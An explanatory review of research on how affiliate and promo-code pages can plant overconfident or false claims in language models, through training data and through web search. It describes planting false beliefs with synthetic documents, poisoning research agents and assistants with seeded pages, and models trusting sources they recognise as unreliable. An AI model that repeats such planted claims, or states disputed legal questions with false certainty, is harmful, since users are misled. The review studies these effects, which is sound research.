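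The researchers began every document with a disclaimer that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Some versions also listed which parts were false. For plausible claims, the disclaimers made little or no difference to what the model believed, even though it could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked. A footnote on a promo-code page therefore can't be expected to stop a model from learning the page's claims. Training the model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the claim was true did prevent the belief.

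These experiments probably exaggerate how much a commercial page can influence a model. The false documents made up half of the training text and no document argued the other side, whereas 50 of the 1,000 pages in the corpus disagree. The experiments also used plainly false claims, while "legal everywhere" is an overconfident answer to an open question.

The timing may matter even more. Slocum and colleagues added their claims after post-training, while a crawled page normally enters the training data before it. In their comparison of models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. That seems to conflict with the brand experiment, in which larger models kept less after tuning. Post-training could explain the difference if it suppresses claims learned earlier but doesn't affect those added later, though the experiments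 differ in too many other ways to show this. A fair test would be to add a false legal claim during pretraining, carry out full post-training, and then ask the model about the claim directly and indirectly.

### Learning which sources to trust

In the news report example, the model could use a page's style to predict its claim. The page's web address would be a clearer cue, but developers usually train on the text alone.

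Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a label helps a model learn from good text when most of the corpus is junk. They trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times in training. The rest described people drawn at random from a population of 100 million, so each appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. The junk reduced the useful knowledge a model could store by up to 20-fold. When the researchers put a special token at the start of each useful biography, the reduction was only twofold, and with the token and 300 repetitions instead of 100, there was none. They compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org and conclude that a model can discover on its own which domains are worth learning from.

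Their junk text was irrelevant, whereas commercial pages are a problem because they are relevant and possibly wrong. The researchers also found that highly repetitive junk did not impair the learning of other facts. This suggests that thousands of copies of a Kalshi page would not harm a model's knowledge of chemistry, but it doesn't show how they would affect its answers about Kalshi.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to the real problem by including a source that was wrong. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", together with questions and answers about xyz. Every definition began with one of two random tags. The definitions always matched the answers under one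 tag and never did under the other. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags but no questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag, because it had learned to take in more from the source that had been right before.

The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. In one test, however, the model learned more from a tag it had never seen than from the one that had proved reliable. The researchers also used artificial data and hadn't shown the same effect with real web text.

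In another experiment, they made the good tag right 95 per cent of the time and the bad tag wrong 95 per cent of the time. The model then relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the answers it had seen, which suggests how a model could come to rely on inaccurate text. This could benefit a national sports broadcaster whose match reports are nearly always accurate, because a model might treat a promo-code page on the same domain as equally reliable. The researchers also warn that widespread misconceptions could look reliable because so much other text agrees with them. In the 1,000-page corpus, the 950 affiliate pages support each other, which makes the news reports look unreliable.

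Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in a document made almost no difference. One possible reason is that they changed the names inside the text, and the training data had no record of those sources being right or wrong.

### Would labelling sources help?

Labelling each document with its source takes little extra work, because crawls already record every page's address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name in front of each document for the first 90 per cent of training, then left it out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without it. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 50 per cent more text.

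It's less clear that the model learned which sources to trust. When the researchers replaced each domain name with a random string, the average score was the same. The model therefore doesn't need the meaning of a name like "wikipedia.org", and may benefit simply from being shown which documents share a domain. The researchers suggest that it might learn to give more weight to useful groups of documents, or might just organise the text better without learning anything about its quality.

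One of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions, which makes it the most relevant to commercial claims. The labelled model scored 38.5 per cent and the ordinary one 35.2. But the ordinary model trained on more text scored 37.8, so adding text without labels achieved most of the same gain. The researchers trained each model only once, and they didn't study what happens after post-training.

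Later tests have given mixed results. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages, with labels that identified the grammar behind each sentence. When the prompt contained only five tokens, models trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 per cent of the time, and those trained with the most detailed labels never did. With 25 tokens, the models trained with labels did slightly better. A model trained with labels apparently has trouble inferring the source of a short text. This could be a problem for chatbots, since questions such as "Is Kalshi legal in Maryland?" are short and have no label.

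*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) found a similar pattern with real web text. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned faster when it saw full web addresses. Its average score improved from 46.7 to 47.8 per cent when the prompt included five worked examples, but only to 46.9 per cent without them. Quality-score labels gave no benefit. The researchers couldn't reproduce Gao and colleagues' gain with domain names, possibly because their data and testing method were different.

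*Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise reports that domain names help, but less than full addresses. Gao and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two. The full address seems the better choice for commercial pages, because it often shows that a page belongs to a broadcaster's promo-code section, while the domain alone would group that page with the broadcaster's match reports.

A model trained with source labels could learn from the corpus of 1,000 pages that promo-code sites write "legal everywhere" and that news sites mostly write "disputed". But a user's question comes from neither kind of site, so the developer would have to specify which kind of source the model should follow when it answers. If the final stage of training has no labels, the penalty again favours a 95 per cent prediction of "legal everywhere".

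Gao and colleagues tried something similar by putting a web address in front of the question. On a test of everyday knowledge, the labelled model scored 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. An invented address could also raise scores, so the model was drawing on associations with the words in the address as well as its training on particular sites. A developer could similarly put a court's address before legal questions. That might produce more careful answers, or it might only produce answers in a judge's style.

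Unlike filtering, labelling lets a developer keep law firms' explanations. Its main weakness is that a web address identifies a page's publisher but not the motive behind the page. The address also can't show whether an accurate page has gone out of date. A developer could add labels for sign-up commissions and the date, but the disclaimer experiment suggests that these may have a limited effect.

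None of these studies tested whether labels change a model's answer when many commercial pages contradict a few reliable ones. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies conflicts between sources, but in text the model reads when it answers rather than in its training data. A fairly simple experiment would be to train two models on the 950 and 50 pages mixed into ordinary web text, one with the pages' addresses and one without, put both through the same post-training, and ask them about Maryland in a dozen ways. If the labelled model still answered "legal everywhere", the developer would have to change the balance of pages instead.

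## How confident text affects calibration

The model trained on the 1,000 Kalshi pages gave the claim "legal everywhere" a probability of 95 per cent. To find out whether that is too high, a tester needs many claims to which the model gave similar probabilities, and a way to score them.

### Two ways to score confidence

Suppose a model gives a probability of 95 per cent to each of 100 legal claims, and 60 of them prove right. Its confidence is 35 points too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this comparison to models whose confidence varies. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

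ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. All 100 claims fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.35.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability and what happened:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

In this formula p_i is the probability the model gave to claim i, and y_i is 1 if the claim proved right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Each of the 60 right claims adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and each of the 40 wrong ones adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the mean is 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.3625. If the model had given every claim 60 per cent, its score would have been 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Even giving every claim 50 per cent, which requires no knowledge of the claims, would have scored 0.25.

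A low ECE can be misleading. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A model that gives 60 per cent to each of 100 claims, of which 60 prove right, has an ECE of zero, but its confidence figures don't help anyone tell the right claims from the wrong ones. A second model gives 90 per cent to 50 of the claims, of which 45 prove right, and 30 per cent to the other 50, of which 15 prove right. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is better, at 0.15 instead of 0.24. ECE also depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between bins.

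### Matching the pages but not the courts

Base models, which have only been pretrained, are often well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, and model size made little difference.

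Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training penalty. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident on a group of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. Lowering its confidence on the whole group would reduce its penalty. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that training tends to find improvements this simple, and they support this assumption with partial theoretical results and experiments.

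However, the penalty measures how closely the model matches its training text. Most web pages are correct about capital cities, so a model that matches them is also calibrated about the world. But if the Kalshi model lowered its probability from 95 to 60 per cent, its average penalty would rise from 0.20 to 0.53, and further training would push the probability back up. The model can therefore be badly calibrated about what courts will decide even when it is perfectly calibrated at predicting web text.

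An average over many subjects can hide overconfidence on one of them. Suppose a model assigns 95 per cent confidence to each of 1,000 claims, 50 of which concern legal questions that affiliates write about. If 30 of the 50 legal claims and 920 of the other 950 are right, the model is right on 950 of the 1,000. It is then perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident by 35 percentage points on the legal questions.

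### Scoring a question with no final answer

Both scores require knowing which claims were right, so for unsettled law a tester could record a model's forecasts of court rulings and score them after the courts rule. This is slow, and some cases end without a decision, as the Jarretts' first case on staking rewards did. The test also needs many separate disputes. A single Supreme Court decision could settle Kalshi's legality in all fifty states at once, and the fifty scores would then provide little more evidence than one.

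The tester could instead compare the model with expert opinion today. If lawyers put the chance that Kalshi's contracts are lawful in Maryland at 40 per cent on average, a model that gives 95 per cent has a squared error of 0.55² = 0.3025. The survey should ask each lawyer for a probability, because if they all thought the chance was 40 per cent and could only answer yes or no, they would all answer no, and the result would look like certainty. The choice of lawyers matters too, since those who work for exchanges and those who work for state regulators would probably give different figures.

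*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) makes this type of comparison for climate science, measuring models' confidence against the confidence levels in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. The researchers acknowledge that the reports' findings are widely available online, so a model may score well because it was trained on them. A new survey of lawyers would avoid that problem as long as its results stayed unpublished.

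A third option is to check only whether the model expresses any doubt. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) sets out instructions for an AI auditor to ask a model about disputed topics, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation, and look for those on which more than 33 per cent of the answers contain no hedging words. This doesn't require knowing who is right, but it can penalise a good answer. "Three appeals courts have ruled against Kalshi and one for it" would count as unhedged even though it describes the dispute exactly, while "Kalshi is probably legal everywhere" would pass without mentioning the dispute.

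### Probability, reported confidence and wording

A model can express confidence in three ways, and the levels can differ. Suppose a model answers that Kalshi is legal in Maryland in 95 of 100 samples. It then assigns that answer a probability of about 95 per cent. It might report 80 per cent if the user asks how sure it is, but write "Yes, Kalshi is legal in Maryland", with no epistemic marker, if the user doesn't ask. Users see only the reported percentage and the wording of the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that testers should state which of the three signals they are measuring, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another.

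*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability of the answer token with the confidence the model reported, for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The token probability tended to be higher, and the reported confidence was often slightly better calibrated. This may be partly because the models reasoned before answering. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was.

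Developers can also change a model's wording separately from its probabilities. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples a model's answers, estimates its confidence from them, and trains it to add a matching hedge, without altering how often it gives each answer. The model's wording would then reflect its own probabilities more accurately. But if affiliate pages had led the model to give an answer a probability of 95 per cent, it would say something like "almost certainly" even if the answer was wrong.

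### Words of certainty in prompts and training text

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) provided early evidence on how models interpret expressions of certainty and doubt. They added 50 epistemic markers to trivia questions, so that a prompt might end with "I'm certain it's", and let the model complete the answer. GPT-3 averaged 47 per cent accuracy after markers of doubt and 40 per cent after markers of certainty. On one set of trivia questions, its accuracy was 42 per cent after "I'm certain it's" and 56 per cent after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The gap was smaller in GPT-4, which scored 82 per cent after hedges and 79 per cent after phrases that assert certainty.

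Expressing confidence as a percentage worked no better than expressing it in words. When prompted with "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 answered 57 per cent of the questions in the same set correctly. Expected calibration error for prompts with percentages ranged from 0.30 to 0.50.

To find out why certainty hurt, the researchers searched the Pile, a widely used pretraining corpus. In its text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, phrases such as "I'm sure" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. Phrases such as "maybe it's" were more common in answers (436) than in questions (222). People asking for help often admitted ignorance with phrases like "I'm sure it's a simple error". Of 100 uses of "100%" that the researchers read, 44 were negated, as in "not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty.

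A model that learned from this text could reasonably associate "I'm sure" with people who don't know the answer. Zhou and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation but didn't test it by changing the training text. The explanation is also hard to apply to affiliate pages. RotoWire wrote "All 50 States" about where Kalshi is legal, without a phrase like "we are certain", so a count of certainty phrases would miss the claim.

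Later studies have found that markers are still unreliable. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) reports that adding markers to factual statements had inconsistent effects on Google's Gemma 3 models. "Possibly" improved calibration, as one would expect, but "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in two instruction-tuned models.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, studied the markers that models produce themselves. They tested seven models on seven question sets, including CaseHOLD, which is about legal rulings. For each marker, such as "fairly certain", they measured how often answers containing it were right, then used that figure to predict accuracy on new questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8 per cent on questions from the same set and 18 per cent on questions from other sets. So a user who learned from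 trivia how far to trust a model's "fairly certain" couldn't rely on that experience for legal questions. Stronger models were more consistent.

The order of the markers may be more stable than their exact meaning, although the evidence conflicts. Liu and colleagues found that markers ranked by accuracy on one question set often had a different order on another, with an average correlation of 0.21. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports a consistent order when markers are ranked by the model's internal confidence instead. Both results could hold if the model is always less confident internally when it uses "probably" than when it uses "certainly", and if that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on some subjects.

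### Raters who mark down doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked why chatbots express so little doubt in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They gave nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 prompts. With a plain prompt, at most 5 per cent of answers contained wording that expressed certainty or doubt. Across the other prompts, many of which asked for such wording, 20 per cent of answers expressed certainty and 14 per cent expressed doubt. The wording carried some information about accuracy, since 47 per cent of the certain answers were wrong, compared with 68 per cent of the doubtful ones.

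The researchers then compared models at different stages of training. Base models and those trained on example answers used more words of doubt than of certainty. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from raters' preferences, the pattern reversed. RLHF usually relies on a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters will like. On average, one open reward model scored plain statements 4.03, phrases of certainty 0.82 and phrases of doubt −1.86.

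The raters' own choices showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Words of doubt appeared in 5.02 per cent of the answers they rejected and 4.47 per cent of those they chose. Words of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the raters didn't reward certainty itself. They preferred plain statements, which other participants trusted about as much as statements marked as certain. Some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse in other ways. That objection doesn't apply to the reward-model test, which used only the opening phrase of each answer.

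Later work supports the finding that preference training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base model and a version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much worse. Training on example answers uses the same penalty as pretraining, so it still pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, while preference training does not.

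Researchers still disagree about which training stage harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that attributed the problem to instruction tuning and synthetic data. *BaseCal* (2026) lists four other proposed causes, including biased rewards and the loss of earlier knowledge during fine-tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

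These results make it harder to blame commercial pages for overconfident answers. A model might learn from its training data that Kalshi's legal status is disputed and still give an unqualified answer because raters disliked hedged ones.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built KalshiBench from contracts on the Kalshi exchange and tested five models on 300 questions. The questions closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and almost half were about sports or politics. The models had to answer yes or no and give a confidence from 0 to 100.

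| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap in points | Share wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

All five models were overconfident on average. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.24 a forecaster would have scored by giving every question a 40 per cent chance, the share of questions that resolved to yes.

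Nel also reports ECE values from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that longer reasoning makes calibration worse. These findings are doubtful because some models seem to have misread the prompt, which asked for confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50 only once, so it was apparently reporting confidence in its own answer. The scoring would then treat "no, 95" as a 95 per cent forecast of yes. Other models seem to have made the same mistake less often. The average confidence in the table is more reliable because it is the same under either reading of the prompt.

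Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six question sets and found an average confidence of 88 per cent against an accuracy of 79 per cent. The gap depended on difficulty. Models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, and overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6 per cent. (The puzzles test reasoning and require no knowledge of law.)

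The researchers built LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. It gives a model a person's sex and current age, then asks for the likely age at death and the probability that this guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers compared the model's probability with the true one from official US life tables rather than with one person's death, much as a tester could compare a legal answer with expert opinion. For guesses within one year, models reported a 34.2 per cent chance of being right when the true chance was 9.6 per cent. For guesses within 20 years, they reported 80.5 per cent when the true chance was 92.0 per cent.

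On LifeEval, the models marketed for reasoning were better calibrated than the others (average ECE of 0.037 versus 0.150), the opposite of what Nel concluded. The models may have seen the life tables in training, but the result is another reason not to accept that reasoning generally harms calibration.

People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. One simple explanation is that confidence tracks difficulty imperfectly, so it falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder. If this explanation applies to models, they would be overconfident on hard legal questions even if their training corpus contained no commercially motivated content.

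Neither study included contested legal questions, although other tests have found models citing invented court cases with complete confidence. Developers have since released newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI had published such results for GPT-4.

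### The missing experiment on confident text

No published experiment appears to have varied the confidence of training text and then measured the model's calibration. The claim that unhedged commercial pages make models overconfident is therefore an inference from how pretraining works and from the studies of repeated claims.

The closest evidence comes from *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), which traces the confidence models report back to training documents. The study covered 11 open models, mostly from the OLMo family, whose training data is public. For each answer, the researchers retrieved ten training documents about the question's subject and ten that resembled the request for a confidence figure, then estimated which set had more influence on the figure the model gave. To do this, they compared how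 training on each document and training on the model's answer would change the model, and treated more similar changes as a sign of greater influence.

In comparisons of influence, documents about the subject won only 0.78 times for every loss in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, but 1.42 times for every loss in the 7-billion-parameter version. Some of the documents that influenced the larger model were unrelated to the question and merely contained words like "confidence". Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. But the two models gave opposite results, and the researchers note that such estimates sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining. They also looked for text about confidence, whereas an affiliate page sounds confident without mentioning it.

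The disclaimer experiment by Slocum and colleagues doesn't fill the gap either, because it measured belief and not calibration.

A direct test would have to separate how often pages make a claim from how firmly they word it. Suppose a developer rewrote all 950 affiliate pages to end with "probably legal everywhere". Those pages would still make up 95 per cent of the total, so the model might keep nearly the same probability and learn to write "probably". Adding 950 news reports that end with "disputed" would cut the share for "legal everywhere" to 950 of 1,950 pages, or 49 per cent, even if the affiliate pages kept their original wording. If this reasoning is right, one-sided pages distort the model's probability, and unhedged wording mainly affects how it phrases the answer.

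### Exams that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of hallucination that doesn't depend on confident web pages. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore get models that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

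They also prove that pretraining would produce errors even if every document were correct. Their proof turns on how well the model could sort valid statements from plausible false ones:

error rate when generating ≳ 2 × error rate when sorting

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses birthdays as an example of facts a model can get wrong even when its training text is correct. No pattern links a person to a date, so a model can't tell a true birthday from a false one unless it has seen the fact often enough. If a fifth of the birthday facts in a corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The paper also predicts more errors when the training text contains mistakes, so bad pages could still contribute.

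The two explanations fit different legal questions. A temporary court order in Louisiana may appear on only one or two pages, so a model asked about it might invent the details. The phrase "legal in all 50 states" is common in the invented corpus, and a model that gives this answer is repeating the corpus. Grading also explains why a model doesn't say "I don't know" better than it explains why a model overstates its confidence as a percentage. Right-or-wrong grading ignores the confidence a model reports, so a model could guess, add that it was only 30 per cent sure, and lose no marks.

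Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers. Suppose a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three and abstaining scored zero. Guessing would then raise the expected score only above 75 per cent confidence, so the model with a 30 per cent chance should abstain. But if a model had learned from affiliate pages to give a claim a 95 per cent probability, its expected score would be 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 points, and it would still answer. If such claims were right only 60 per cent of the time, it would lose 0.6 points per answer on average, and further training on those scores could teach it to abstain. That training needs an answer key, which doesn't exist for legal questions the courts haven't settled.

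## How assistants with web search use commercial pages

Live search is the second route from a commercial page to a user, and it starts only when the user asks a question.

### From question to answer

Suppose the person in Baltimore asks a chatbot with web search whether they can legally trade on Sunday's game. The model turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "is Kalshi legal in Maryland". A search engine returns a ranked list of addresses, each with a snippet of text. Software selects some of the results, may fetch the full pages, and puts their text into the model's context with the question. The model then writes an answer, usually with links to some of the pages.

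The wording of a query probably has a large effect on which pages come up. "Is Kalshi legal in Maryland" is nearly the title of a templated page, whereas "Kalshi Fourth Circuit ruling" should bring up news reports and the decision itself. Systems that write long reports send many queries, but they may still get the same pages repeatedly. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems. On each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that turned up for more than one question.

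AI search engines also choose different pages from traditional search engines. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compares six AI engines with two traditional ones on 55,936 questions. The AI engines gave only 4.3 links per answer on average, and their sources tended to be less popular websites. They favoured readable pages with a deeply structured layout. Bevendorff and colleagues found similar traits in high-ranking product pages. AI engines may therefore cite a little-known affiliate site if it has clear headings.

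The model may see only part of a page. The three systems that Zhang and colleagues tested received only search snippets of about 25 words each from Reddit threads, because Reddit blocked them from fetching the full threads. One of the systems also cuts the combined text of all its pages to 1,000 words at each step. Cuts like these can separate a claim at the top of a page from the warning at the bottom. A snippet from RotoWire's page could easily contain "All 50 States" and leave out the legal challenges.

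### Speed, corrections and citations

A page published today can influence a chatbot's answers through search as soon as a search engine has indexed it, but it can influence a model's training only when a developer builds a new corpus. This speed also helps accurate pages. A model that finished training in early autumn 2026 can't have learned about the Fourth Circuit's November ruling in training, but it can find a report of it by searching.

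Errors are also easier to undo. If the publisher corrects its Maryland page, the next search can return the corrected text, though Zhang and colleagues point out that search engines take time to register changes. The correction doesn't change a model already trained on the old version.

Assistants that search the web usually give the user links to check. A link to a promo-code page is a sign that the answer may rest on marketing. But the user has to open the links, and there may be many. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Google's Gemini Deep Research cited about 29 pages per report, while OpenAI's equivalent cited about four. A page can also influence the answer without being cited.

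Training still matters because it can affect both the search queries a model writes and the pages it treats as accurate. *Whose Facts Win?* cites earlier research in which models given conflicting pages tended to favor the one that agreed with what they had learned in training. A model trained on the corpus with 950 "legal everywhere" pages might therefore favor a promo-code page over a report of the Fourth Circuit ruling, and searching would then reinforce its false belief.

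### Which sources models believe

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an early study of real web pages, paired contested questions such as "is aspartame linked to cancer" with pages that argued for yes or no, then tested which features of a page changed the model's answer. Relevance to the question mattered a lot, but scientific references and a neutral tone, which people find important, mattered very little. By that standard, a page titled "Is Kalshi Legal in Maryland?" would be highly convincing to a model. However, the models tested are now more than two years old, so the study is best read as the starting point for later work.

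Wan and colleagues studied the content of pages and not who published them. The researchers behind *Whose Facts Win?* filled that gap with 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, and presented each pair as two tables. They then measured how far a model's answer shifted when they named a source for each table:

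preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to the answer in table A. Suppose a model gives 55 per cent to a founding date of 1950 when neither table has a source. If this rises to 70 per cent when that date is attributed to a government agency and the rival date to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

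Most models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. But when two social media accounts gave the same answer in separate tables, every model preferred it to the government's, and the average shift was 34 points. The shift was only 6 points when the researchers named both accounts above a single table, but 30 points when one account's table appeared twice. The models were responding mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed.

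If a search returns one court decision and six affiliate pages that copied "legal in all 50 states" from each other, the six pages could outweigh the decision. Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. A 4-billion-parameter model, trained to give the same answer with and without the repetition and prompted to consider its sources, shifted by 9.6 points instead of 45.9 in the comparison between a government source and no source. It kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government source.

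The models also rarely declined to answer. With no sources named, they had no way to tell which table was right, yet seven of the 13 gave less than 3 per cent to the option "Can't be answered". This result may not carry over to legal questions, because the models had to choose an option without reasoning first and all the facts were fictional. The tests also had no commercial category, so they don't show where models would rank a promo-code site.

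### Knowing that a source is bad

A model may identify a bad source and use it anyway. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measured this with three tasks on invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and 4chan, and each document had a matching web address. The researchers told the models being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources.

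In one task, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, so the model should have said it didn't know. In another, a reliable document contradicted the untrustworthy one. In the last, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything from the untrustworthy document. The table gives the failure rates when the untrustworthy document came from 4chan and the reliable one, if any, came from the *New York Times*.

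| Model | Only 4chan had an answer | The two sources disagreed | Summary of both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 24.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 13.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 3.0% | 54.3% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the newspaper when the sources disagreed, but it nearly always repeated 4chan's claims when it had no other source. A promo-code page may therefore do the most harm on narrow questions where the search finds no court ruling or news report to contradict it, such as how Maryland law treats a customer rather than the company.

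The models could identify the better sources when asked. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described fan fiction as creative writing and not a factual source, but its summary then named a grant programme that existed only in the fan fiction.

Models had more trouble telling reliable pages from unreliable ones when both looked like news. Given two real articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, GPT-4o failed 28.8 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 20.3 per cent on the invented documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24.0 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 9.3 per cent. Promo-code pages on news sites could cause the same confusion. All five models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

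### Optimisation aimed at chatbots

Marketers have started to write for AI answers as they did for search rankings. They call this generative engine optimisation (GEO) or answer engine optimisation. Much of it is ordinary marketing, but some operators plant false content. On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer rights programme exposed businesses that seeded fake reviews online. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports that these businesses could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese assistants within hours. Chinese regulators have since begun an enforcement campaign.

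Luo and Chen measured the effect without misleading real shoppers by saving ten search results for each of 225 products and replacing a real brand with an invented one in the saved copies. They asked 12 models for recommendations and counted how often the invented brand appeared in the answers. It never appeared in 275 checks with the original pages. The table shows the results for seven of the models when the top three of the ten pages contained the invented brand.

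| Model | All 15 product categories | Phones and computers | Dining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| o4-mini | 28.4% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 33.3% | 80.0% |

Two smaller open models, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral 3, recommended the invented brand more than 73 per cent of the time. The main test was in Chinese, but eight of the 12 models had rates in a smaller English test within 10 percentage points of those in Chinese.

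The difference between phones and restaurants is the best evidence here on how training and retrieval interact. Without any web pages, models largely agreed on which phone brands to recommend but disagreed about restaurants. Across the 15 categories, models tended to recommend the invented brand more often where they agreed less (a correlation of −0.65). Luo and Chen conclude that firm knowledge from training protects a model against bad pages. This helps only if the knowledge is right, since a model that had firmly learned "legal everywhere" might resist a correct page just as well.

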